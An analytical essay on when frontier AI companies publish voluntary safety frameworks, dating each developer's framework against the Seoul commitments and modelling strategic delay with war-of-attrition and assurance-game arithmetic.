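# When competing AI developers make voluntary safety commitments: waiting for rivals and going first

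## What counts as a safety commitment, and when has a developer made one?

An AI developer makes a voluntary safety commitment when it publicly promises, without being legally required to, that it will take or refrain from some action for the sake of safety. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, have made many such promises since 2023. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

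The first AI developer to publish a safety framework did so in September 2023. Others followed over the next two years or more, and some that had promised one took longer still. One explanation is that the later developers waited to see what their rivals would do. Testing that explanation requires first defining a commitment and establishing the day a developer made it.

### Frameworks, joint pledges and single promises

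A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply when they appear. Companies use different titles (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but the contents overlap. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, in *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, group the contents into risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025 and found capability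 thresholds in nine of them (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

A joint pledge is a commitment that several developers sign as one text, usually at a government's invitation. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, matter most for the timing of frameworks. The signatories promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework, so a joint pledge can commit developers to making a further commitment by a set date. Developers can also join a pledge later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has an entry for 7 February 2025 adding more organisations to the list.

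A developer can also promise one specific thing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying pre-training (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Another such promise is to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with close to an employee's access.

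In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford treats company policies and joint pledges as stages of one process, in which individual policies grow into shared commitments, then industry practice and sometimes law. This fairly describes how some industries got their safety rules, but a developer does not necessarily move through the stages in order, and being early in one stage does not necessarily make it early in the next.

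Whether OpenAI kept its commitments on outside evaluation in the autumn of 2026 may depend on which commitment is being judged. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for independent evaluators. OpenAI also signed a joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories undertook to work with external auditors or evaluators. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it plausible that these agreements satisfied the accord but argued that they fell short of Altman's pledge.

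### Four dates for one commitment

A commitment has up to four dates: the day the developer announces it, the day the developer publishes the full terms, the day the terms take effect, and the day the developer first acts on them.

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside assessors, but the details and the first published result came later. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained the approach and reported that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR published the first result on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at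 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders could still see only part of how Anthropic was carrying out the promise, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A developer can also act before it announces anything. When Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, it was already under way. He said it had let Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

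Developers sometimes take a long time to act on a commitment. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their systems for testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access (cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

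Which date to use depends on the question. For rivals' reactions, it is the date of the announcement, because rivals can respond to a promise only once they have heard of it. A competitor could not have responded to Anthropic's delay in mid-November, for example, unless word had leaked. For the burden on the developer, it is the date the terms start to constrain it. For safety itself, it is the date somebody acted differently, which is usually the hardest of the four dates to establish from public documents.

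### xAI, from signature to final text

xAI's framework is a good test of how far the choice of date can move a developer between "early" and "late", because the company published it in stages.

On 21 May 2024, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed xAI among the sixteen signatories at Seoul. The text they signed, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each of them to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set out thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable.

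xAI (2025) published a "first draft iteration" of its Risk Management Framework as that summit met; the file name carries the date 10 February 2025. The company expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and planned an updated version within three months. It named the tests it might use, but in place of thresholds it printed "X%", with an example in brackets: 15% on a test of practical virology, 65% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. It left the actual thresholds for reducing malicious use to a future version. xAI (2025) then reissued the draft in a file dated 20 February. The reissue had a new exception, allowing Grok to answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was easy to find anyway, and it repeated the three-month promise. The revision was therefore due on 10 May or on 20 May, depending on which draft one counts from.

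xAI did not publish one on either day. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, counted the deadline from the earlier draft, and its finding that xAI had missed it was reported on 14 May (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The same article misdates the Seoul summit to February, so dates are better taken from the original documents. By mid-July xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers customarily publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

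The final text is dated 20 August 2025. xAI (2025) dropped the restriction to future models and replaced the draft's placeholders with numbers. xAI may deploy a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI published its first model card at the same time. This is the earliest public sign of the company reporting on a model alongside a framework, though a model card alone does not show that the framework changed any decision.

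| Date | Event | Time since signature |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | xAI signs the Seoul commitments | – |
| 10 February 2025 | First draft, with placeholder thresholds | Just under 9 months |
| 10 or 20 May 2025 | Promised revision falls due | About 12 months |
| 20 August 2025 | Final text, with numbers, and first model card | 15 months |

xAI signed the same text on the same day as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so by date of signature it was as early as anyone. If its draft counts, xAI also met the summit deadline, as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did, but if only the final version counts, it was about six months behind those three.

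There is a case for counting the draft. It was public and fairly specific about methods, and the Seoul text lets signatories change their approach as long as they explain the changes. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such documents, lists it under published company policies, with "(Draft)" after the title. But the draft did not apply to any model xAI then had or was building, and no one can determine from a threshold of "X%" when a risk has become intolerable. August 2025 is the better date for "published in full", while February is the right date for the narrower question of whether xAI produced a document by the deadline.

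It is even less clear when the terms took effect. The heading of the August text gives only the date it was last updated. On 30 December, xAI (2025) updated it as a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that, in its words, "complies with" California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the document was no longer purely voluntary from this point. xAI (2026) first included an "Effective Date", 30 June 2026, at the top of the next version.

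### Strategic delay and other reasons for being late

Strategic delay occurs when a developer could make a commitment now but postpones it because of what rivals have done or may do. The term does not cover developers that cannot yet write a credible framework, or those that could but wait for reasons unrelated to competitors.

Several such reasons are plausible. A developer may have no dangerous model yet. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company well behind the frontier may see little to commit to. A young company may have few of the specialists needed to test for dangerous capabilities. Lawyers may want time to review the text, and they have reason to be cautious. Wildeford points out that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do. A published practice may therefore later become a standard by which a judge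 measures the company. Or the management may not care much, in which case rivals' conduct would make no difference to it.

These explanations predict different timing. If a developer is waiting for its rivals, its publication date should shift when theirs do. A developer short of staff should publish once it has hired people, regardless of what its rivals do, and one without a dangerous model should publish when its models become more capable. But a shared deadline can produce the same pattern as mutual waiting. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, all arriving together. The companies may have been watching one another, but all five had also promised the same thing by the same date.

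The evidence on xAI's motive is limited and mixed. In its February draft, xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control, meaning situations in which humans can no longer direct or stop a system, were "not yet fully developed". That fits a shortage of capacity, as does the August text's new biology and chemistry test, which xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. But the August threshold for dishonesty, less than 1 in 2, is the same figure that the draft had offered as an example, so xAI did not need six months to produce that number. Weak models may explain part of the record. xAI wrote in August that its systems remained below a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied on a basic refusal policy there, but it already thought extra filters necessary in biology. Indifference is also hard to rule out. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, welcomed the Seoul commitments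 on the day as a foundation for domestic regulation, but a sentence in a press release takes little effort, so it is weak evidence against indifference.

Nothing in either draft depends on what other developers do. xAI missed its own deadline by about three months. The cause is unknown, and nothing in these documents links the delay to a rival.

### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show under what conditions waiting would benefit a developer, but not why xAI was late. The simplest setting has two developers, A and B, each of which either commits or waits.

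| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | Both bear the cost, and the shared risk falls most | A bears the cost; B may gain ground and still enjoys some of the lower risk |
| **A waits** | B bears the cost; A may gain ground and still enjoys some of the lower risk | Neither bears a cost, and the shared risk stays as it was |

A *payoff* is a single number for how much a player values one of these four outcomes, taking into account everything it cares about, such as profit, reputation and the danger of an accident. Two companies can assign different payoffs to the same outcome, for example because one sells to customers who ask about safety and the other does not.

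A *best response* is the choice that gives a player its highest payoff, taking the other's choice as fixed. A's best response to "B commits" is the choice that gives A the higher payoff in the left-hand column. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player would gain by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for both players. A table like this one may have one or more equilibria, depending on the payoffs, and Wildeford's description of AI companies as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" is a claim about what those payoffs are.

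The table doesn't account for time, so describing a decision to wait requires two more terms. The *discount rate* measures how much less a player values a payoff that comes later. At 10% a year, a payoff of 110 next year is worth 100 today. A company racing to release its next product may have a high discount rate, so distant benefits, such as a safer industry in five years, would count for little in its decision.

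The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose a rival that has not yet committed has a 10% chance of committing each month. The chance that it still has not committed after three months is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. After a year it is about 28%, and the average wait is ten months. The same arithmetic applies to a new law or a serious accident, either of which could end the wait before any rival commits.

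## What do the dates of published safety frameworks show?

Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its own 90 days after Anthropic, Google DeepMind 241 days after, and Meta 503 days after. Of the twelve companies that METR counted with frameworks in December 2025, seven had published theirs about 500 days or more after Anthropic.

The table lists the first public version of each framework, whatever its label. If neither the document nor the company's announcement gives the day of publication, "by" marks the latest possible date based on other evidence.

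| Developer | Framework | First published | Days after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | 90 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 241 |
| NAVER | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 | 272 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By 6 July 2024 | 291 at most |
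| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | 503 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | 506 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | 10 February 2025 | 510 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By 11 February 2025 | 511 at most |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By 11 February 2025 | 511 at most |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | 501 to 528 |
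| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By 31 March 2025 | 559 at most |

Anthropic (2023) announced its policy on the day it took effect, so it has only one possible date. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, has two. NAVER (2024) printed 17 June 2024 on the framework and issued a press release that day, but the English web version is from 7 August. The June date is better because the company had already made the framework public by then. Magic, a start-up building models that write code, published its policy no later than 6 July 2024, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described it in his newsletter (Clark 2024, *Import AI 378*).

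Wildeford listed the Microsoft and Amazon frameworks as new at the Paris summit, which closed on 11 February 2025. An entry on METR's website dated 8 February also names both companies, but it was probably edited later, because it also names xAI, whose draft is dated 10 February. The entry therefore does not establish that the Microsoft and Amazon frameworks were published by 8 February.

The file name of Cohere's framework gives only the month. NVIDIA appears in METR's (2025) March review of frameworks. An earlier copy of METR's index, made after xAI's draft was out, listed NVIDIA as having no framework, which suggests that NVIDIA published after 10 February.

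Going by these dates, none of the twelve published a first framework between early July 2024 and 3 February 2025, a gap of about seven months. Six of them published their first in February 2025.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The obvious explanation for the February rush is a deadline that most of these companies had accepted on 21 May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the sixteen companies that signed that day were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, Samsung Electronics and NAVER from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) from the United Arab Emirates.

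Most of the text, as reproduced by AGORA, is about how the companies would act. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They would also describe their safeguards for keeping risk below the thresholds and the process they would follow if a model reached one. If no safeguard was sufficient, they would not develop or deploy the model.

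Companies were to demonstrate all this by publishing a framework, so a company could meet the deadline with a document that left much of the rest undone. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. That exception might justify a shorter framework, but it is hard to see how it could justify having none.

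Companies had to publish "by the upcoming AI Summit in France"; the text did not give a calendar date. The summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, the dates on the cover of CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. There was no penalty for missing the deadline, and the text did not assign any outside body to check who had met it.

The UK government announced that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had, so thirteen of the sixteen had yet to publish one. By the end of the Paris summit, six of those thirteen (NAVER, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) had published something, and Cohere may have as well. About half met the deadline, and only NAVER published months early.

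At least two of the companies linked their timing to the Seoul pledge. Meta (2025) presented its framework as in line with the commitment it had made there, and G42 (2025) mentioned signing the pledge at the top of its press release. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised Meta for keeping the commitment but noted that publishing was not entirely Meta's choice.

Companies that already had frameworks also published updates around the time of the summit. Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February. Three days later, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported progress on the company's commitments from earlier summits. The summit therefore probably influenced the timing both by setting a deadline for companies without a framework and by giving every company an opportunity to publicise its safety work.

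### Measuring the bunching

To measure the rush, this section uses a 30-day window, from 27 January to 25 February 2025, which runs from fourteen days before the summit began to fourteen days after it ended. The window makes up about 11% of the 280 days from the day after the Seoul signing to the end of the window.

Leaving out Cohere and NVIDIA for the moment, seven companies published a first framework in those 280 days. NAVER and Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024, and Meta, G42, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the window. At an even rate of one framework every 40 days, the expected number in the window would have been 0.75. The actual number was five, nearly seven times as many.

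Including the two omitted companies, Cohere and NVIDIA, would not weaken this result. The count would rise to six of eight if one of them published inside the window, or seven of nine if both did. A company that published later would fall outside the 280 days and not be counted. Magic's policy might conceivably have come out before Seoul, but then the count would be five of six and the dates more tightly bunched.

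If each company had picked its day independently and at random, each would have had a 30 in 280 chance of landing in the window. The next table shows how likely the observed bunching would then be, and how much that likelihood depends on the less certain entries.

| Frameworks counted | In the window | Expected with an even spread | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 5 of 7 | 0.75 | About 1 in 4,000 |
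| Without xAI, because it published a draft | 4 of 6 | 0.64 | About 1 in 600 |
| Without Microsoft and Amazon, because their exact days are uncertain | 3 of 5 | 0.54 | About 1 in 100 |
| Without any of these three | 2 of 4 | 0.43 | About 1 in 17 |

Readers can check the last row by hand. The chance that none of the four lands in the window is 0.893 to the fourth power, or 0.636. The chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.107 × 0.893³, or 0.305. The chance that two or more do is the remainder, 0.059, or about 1 in 17.

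An even spread therefore describes the publication dates poorly, though how poorly depends on whether Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are counted. There is good evidence for counting all three, since Wildeford saw the Microsoft and Amazon frameworks at the time and xAI's unfinished draft was public. Nobody chose the window to fit the data, because the companies had agreed on the summit as their deadline before any of the seven, except possibly Magic, had published.

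The calculation assumes that the companies chose their dates independently, which they did not, since six of the seven had signed the same text with the same deadline. The five publications in the window may therefore be closer to one event than to five. The odds of 1 in 4,000 are evidence against an even spread, but not for any particular explanation of the bunching. Adding more companies with the same deadline would only confirm that the deadline mattered.

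### Signatories without a framework

Four more organisations joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) named them as NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. That made twenty signatories. Their positions as of December 2025 were as follows.

| Position in December 2025 | Signed at Seoul, May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
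| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Magic |
| Published one after signing | NAVER, Meta, G42, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere | NVIDIA |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Had published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, TII, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

According to METR, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without producing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on a user's own device. Whether either company met its promise depends on how strictly one reads the words "focused on severe risks" in the Seoul text, and a literal reading counts against IBM.

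Inflection's absence is the most surprising. On the day of the signing its co-founder, Reid Hoffman, said the company looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" in France. Around nineteen months later METR still found no framework to list. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had called it imperative to give priority to robust safety measures, while TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, had spoken of outlining a roadmap for AI. Mistral did not contribute to the statements that the UK government published. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline, so nobody could have expected a serious framework from them by then, but they had still not published one ten months later.

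METR's list dates from December 2025, so it doesn't cover whether any of the six published a framework in 2026. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and twelve from the same companies in December, so the February rush did not start a steady flow of new frameworks.

This does not fit well with a simple account of strategic delay, in which a company waits only for the leading developers to commit. By the spring of 2025, the leaders had all published safety frameworks, as had most of the large firms behind them, so such a company had no reason left to wait.

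But companies may compare themselves with closer rivals. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are all Chinese and none had published, so each could have been waiting for the other two. This explanation fits TII less well, because G42, also from the Emirates, published on 6 February 2025 and TII had not followed by December. Any of the six could also have delayed for the reasons discussed earlier that have nothing to do with rivals.

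### Betas, drafts and thresholds left for later

Several companies published a first version and openly left part of the work for later, starting with the first framework, from Anthropic (2023). The company compared the approach to building an aeroplane while flying it. Its framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. It defined ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its own models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level of risk. One way for a model to reach ASL-3 was to pass half of a listed set of tests for acting autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model.

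The title of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) marked it as provisional. OpenAI replaced it 484 days after publication, with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described Google DeepMind's first version as exploratory, with the aim of fully implementing it by early 2025, so its publication date marks the start of a trial period of some months.

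Magic left more open. It gave only illustrative outlines of dangerous levels of ability and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying models that exceeded the current frontier in coding. Meta's first framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, though Meta did not call it a draft. The later, renamed version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control. NAVER called its 2024 text a "Beta" when it published version 2.0, although the title page of the 2024 text does not use that word. xAI, as described earlier, printed "X%" in place of its thresholds.

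These gaps differ in how easily an outsider can tell when the company should have filled them. xAI promised a revision within three months, so outsiders could see that it was late. Anthropic and Magic tied the missing parts to what their models could do. That is sensible, because a test for an ability that no model has yet is hard to design, but the company then runs the tests that determine when it must fulfill its promise.

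In METR's comparison, three of the twelve frameworks, those of NAVER, Cohere and NVIDIA, have no capability thresholds. This does not by itself break the Seoul promise, which lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk or deployment setting.

Provisional labels make the dates harder to compare, because a company can publish early or meet a deadline more easily with a beta or draft. But excluding every unfinished text would go too far, since even Anthropic would then have had no framework in September 2023. A fairer test is whether the company had specified enough to govern the models it was running or building at the time. Anthropic's first version meets this test because it assigned Claude 2 to a level and set out what that level required. xAI's draft fails because it covered none of the models xAI was running or building. Dating xAI's framework from its final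 text of 20 August 2025 increases its gap from 510 days to 701.

### What the dates leave open about motive

For thirteen of the Seoul signatories, the date of publication differs from the date they decided to commit, because they had all publicly promised a framework together on 21 May 2024. If they waited for rivals, they did so before that day, by holding back from acting alone, or afterwards, by delaying the framework they had promised. Publication dates can only provide evidence of the later delay.

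The dates do not show whether Meta was waiting for its rivals. The three best-known rivals all had frameworks once Google DeepMind published in May 2024, but Meta took another 262 days. This suggests that Meta was not waiting for those three, and was working towards the deadline or at least saw no reason to be early. The delay would also fit Meta waiting to see whether Microsoft and Amazon would keep their promise.

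The order within the February cluster is no more informative. G42 published three days after Meta, and xAI four days after G42. A company is unlikely to write and approve a framework in three days, particularly one that came with a new governance board, as G42's did. If G42 was reacting to Meta, it released a text it already had, but it could just as easily have chosen the date weeks earlier.

Companies also begin work on their frameworks long before they publish them. On 26 October 2023, OpenAI (2023) said it was developing its Preparedness Framework, 37 days after Anthropic published its policy and 53 days before OpenAI published its own. The 90-day gap between the two publications is consistent with OpenAI having started either after seeing Anthropic's policy or well before it came out.

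Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened, which also suggests that it wanted to have one in place when it signed. But Dragan and colleagues did not mention the summit in their announcement, and the timing could be a coincidence.

The companies' own explanations are only weak evidence of why they published when they did. Meta and G42 cited the Seoul commitments, and the timing supports them. But a company that had waited for its rivals would also have had good reason to cite the commitments, since keeping a promise sounds better than watching competitors. Better evidence would be an internal record showing that managers held back a finished framework, or a case in which one developer changed its date and the others then changed theirs.

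The February cluster lacks variation because nearly all of the companies had the same deadline and could see the same rivals. Magic is an exception. It published by July 2024, seven months before it joined the Seoul commitments, when it had no deadline and most of the larger companies had not yet published. Magic, at least, did not need to have made a commitment or to see most larger companies publish first. But it also had less to lose, as a small start-up whose obligations would begin only when its models passed the frontier in coding.

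## Why would a developer wait for its rivals to commit?

Economists have at least four explanations for why a company might hold back from a step it could take now. It may hope that a rival will bear the cost instead. It may be willing to act only if others do. It may want to see how a rival fares first. Or it may expect whoever moves first to do only a little and leave the rest to the others. Each explanation comes from a model written for something other than AI safety, and each implies a different pattern of commitment dates.

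The numbers below are illustrative because no source gives a measured cost of a safety commitment to a developer. Time is in years and payoffs are in arbitrary units. The discount rate, r, is 0.1 (10% a year) unless stated otherwise.

### The war of attrition

In a war of attrition, each player waits in the hope that the other will act first, even though waiting harms them both. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to explain conflicts between animals, and economists later used it to study price wars and bargaining. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) applied it to public goods, which benefit everybody once somebody takes on the burden of providing them. For example, a village needs only one person to slay its dragon, but everyone would prefer that somebody else do it.

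Suppose two developers, A and B, could each make a commitment that lowers the risk of an accident damaging the whole industry. Once either commits, both gain v a year indefinitely. The one that commits pays a one-time cost, c. The other free-rides, meaning that it gets the benefit without paying the cost.

A benefit of v a year forever is worth v/r today. Committing is therefore worth v/r − c to a developer, and having its rival commit is worth v/r. Suppose A is ready to commit but considers waiting a short interval dt longer. B's hazard rate, h, is its chance per year of committing.

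- Waiting may pay off. With probability h × dt, B commits during the interval and A saves c, so the expected gain is h × c × dt.
- Waiting also postpones something worth v/r − c. The loss is r × (v/r − c) × dt, which simplifies to (v − rc) × dt.

The two are equal when h = v/c − r. A would wait if B's rate were higher than this and commit at once if it were lower. At this rate A is indifferent, so it is willing to choose its own date at random. The same reasoning applied to B gives A's rate. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) derives the general version, in which each player's rate depends on how fast the other's payoff from moving first is falling and how much the other would gain by moving second.

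With v = 2 and c = 4, each developer commits at a rate of 0.4 a year. Their combined rate is 0.8 a year, so the average wait for the first commitment is 1/0.8, or 1.25 years. The wait rises steeply with the cost.

| Cost of committing (c) | Each developer's rate (h) | Average wait for the first commitment | Chance that neither has committed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 a year | 7 months | 3% |
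| 4 | 0.4 a year | 1.25 years | 20% |
| 8 | 0.15 a year | 3.3 years | 55% |
| 16 | 0.025 a year | 20 years | 90% |

In every row, a developer would gain by committing alone, since even at a cost of 16 it would get a benefit worth 20. Developers delay only because each hopes to get the same 20 without bearing the cost, and on average they gain nothing by waiting. When the cost is 4, each can expect 16 from the waiting game, the same as it would get by committing on the first day. If A did commit on the first day, A would still get 16 and B would get 20.

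Adding developers makes the wait longer. With five developers instead of two, and the cost still at 4, the average wait for the first commitment rises from 1.25 years to two years, because each developer can now hope that one of four others will commit first. *Let George Do It* describes a similar effect in a one-shot version of the problem, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, in which the chance that nobody volunteers rises with the size of the group.

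So far both developers know each other's costs. Bliss and Nalebuff assumed that each player knows only its own, and found an equilibrium in which players with higher costs hold out longer, so the one with the lowest cost volunteers. Suppose each developer knows only that its rival's cost lies between 2 and 6, with every value equally likely. A developer with a cost of 2 then commits at once. Unless its rival commits first, one with a cost of 3 waits five months, one with a cost of 4 about fifteen months, and one with a cost of 5 three years and four months. A long wait before the first commitment therefore means that neither developer has a low cost.

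If the costs are known and unequal, the developer with the higher cost is more likely to go first in the model, though it is hard to believe that real companies would behave like this. Each developer's rate of committing has to keep the other indifferent between committing and waiting, so it depends on the other's cost. If A's cost is 4 and B's is 8, A commits at a rate of 0.15 a year and B at 0.4, so B goes first 73% of the time.

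There are also equilibria with no delay. If everyone expects A to commit at once, B's best response is to wait, and A's best response to B's waiting is to commit. Hendricks and colleagues found that drawn-out waiting is most likely when the game has no fixed end or when the players are alike. In *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) cast doubt on drawn-out waiting even in games with no fixed end, when the players get different payoffs from giving in and the payoff from holding out varies at random.

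A fixed end date changes when developers commit, and AI companies often know that a summit or a law is coming. Suppose a law will arrive in three years and bring both developers the same benefit, and each will give up only 2 to obey it because neither will lose ground to the other. If each would have to give up 4 to commit alone, either may do so during about the first 22 months. After that, the law is close enough to be worth waiting for, and neither commits in the last 14 months.

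If B's cost is 5 instead, A may as well commit on the first day. B is the first to reach the point where it would rather wait for the law than commit. From then on, A knows that B will not commit, so A would commit immediately. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to commit earlier either, and A gains nothing by waiting for it.

All these versions predict that exactly one developer commits. Once it has, the others get the benefit and gain nothing by following. This prediction assumes that one commitment is enough. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguished cases in which safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts from cases in which it depends on the least or the greatest effort anyone makes. The war of attrition fits the greatest-effort case. A published test for dangerous biological knowledge might be an example, because every developer can use it once one has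 paid to design it. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is closer to the least-effort case. The public is still exposed if a single rival releases a similar model, so the developer needs its rivals to make the same promise.

### The assurance game

In an assurance game, each player prefers to commit if the others do, but not otherwise. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether this kind of problem could leave an industry stuck with an outdated technical standard. All the companies might be better off with a new standard, but a company that switches alone is incompatible with the rest.

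Suppose the two developers have the following payoffs per year, with A's first in each cell.

| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 2, 2 | −3, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither developer chooses at random. In one, both commit, and neither wants to withdraw because that would lower its payoff from 2 to 1. In the other, both wait, and neither wants to commit alone because that would lower its payoff from 0 to −3.

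If the two developers must decide at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B committing. Committing is worth 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, to A, and waiting is worth p, so committing is better only if p is above 3/4. A developer that thinks its rival is 70% likely to commit will therefore wait, even though both would prefer to commit together.

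The problem looks much easier if one developer can move first and the other can see it. Once A has committed, B gets 2 a year by matching and 1 by waiting, so B matches. A loses 3 a year until then and gains 2 a year afterwards. If B matches after T years, A's total payoff is (5e^(−rT) − 3)/r, which is positive if T is less than ln(5/3)/r. This limit is about 5.1 years at r = 0.1 and 1.7 years at r = 0.3, a plausible rate for a company that thinks the next product cycle will decide its future.

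This fits one of Farrell and Saloner's results. Companies with identical preferences and complete information do not stay trapped in an old standard when a better one is available. Developers may still delay if matching takes time, since each would rather go second. With a lag of one year, going first is worth about 15.2 and going second about 19.0, so the two are again in a war of attrition over who starts. The same method as before gives an average wait of about 1.25 years. If the second developer could match within a month, the average wait would fall to about a month. A rival that has already drafted a framework can therefore shorten the wait without publishing anything, if the others know about the draft.

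The result also depends heavily on what a developer earns by not matching. If that payoff rises from 1 to 3, perhaps because customers leave the developer that has slowed down for the one that has not, B gets 3 a year by waiting and 2 by matching, so it never matches. A can foresee this, so it does not commit. Each now does better by waiting whatever the other does, and the assurance game has become the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford saw among AI companies. A shift in what customers want is enough to cause this, even if the companies' attitude to safety stays the same.

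Real developers don't know each other's payoffs, so they don't know which of these two games they are in. B's payoff from waiting might be 1, in which case it will match A's commitment, or 3, in which case it never will. If matching would take a year, A gains about 15.2 by going first when B will match and loses 30 when B won't, so going first is worthwhile only if A thinks the probability that B will match is above 66%. If matching would take two years, that probability has to be above 73%.

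Now suppose both developers would match a rival's commitment, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other would. Neither will go first, though both would gladly follow, so they can stay uncommitted indefinitely. Farrell and Saloner called this outcome "excess inertia" and found that it can occur when information is incomplete. Much of the problem is that A can't withdraw its commitment. If A could drop it after a year without a match, with no further loss, it would go first at any q above 16%.

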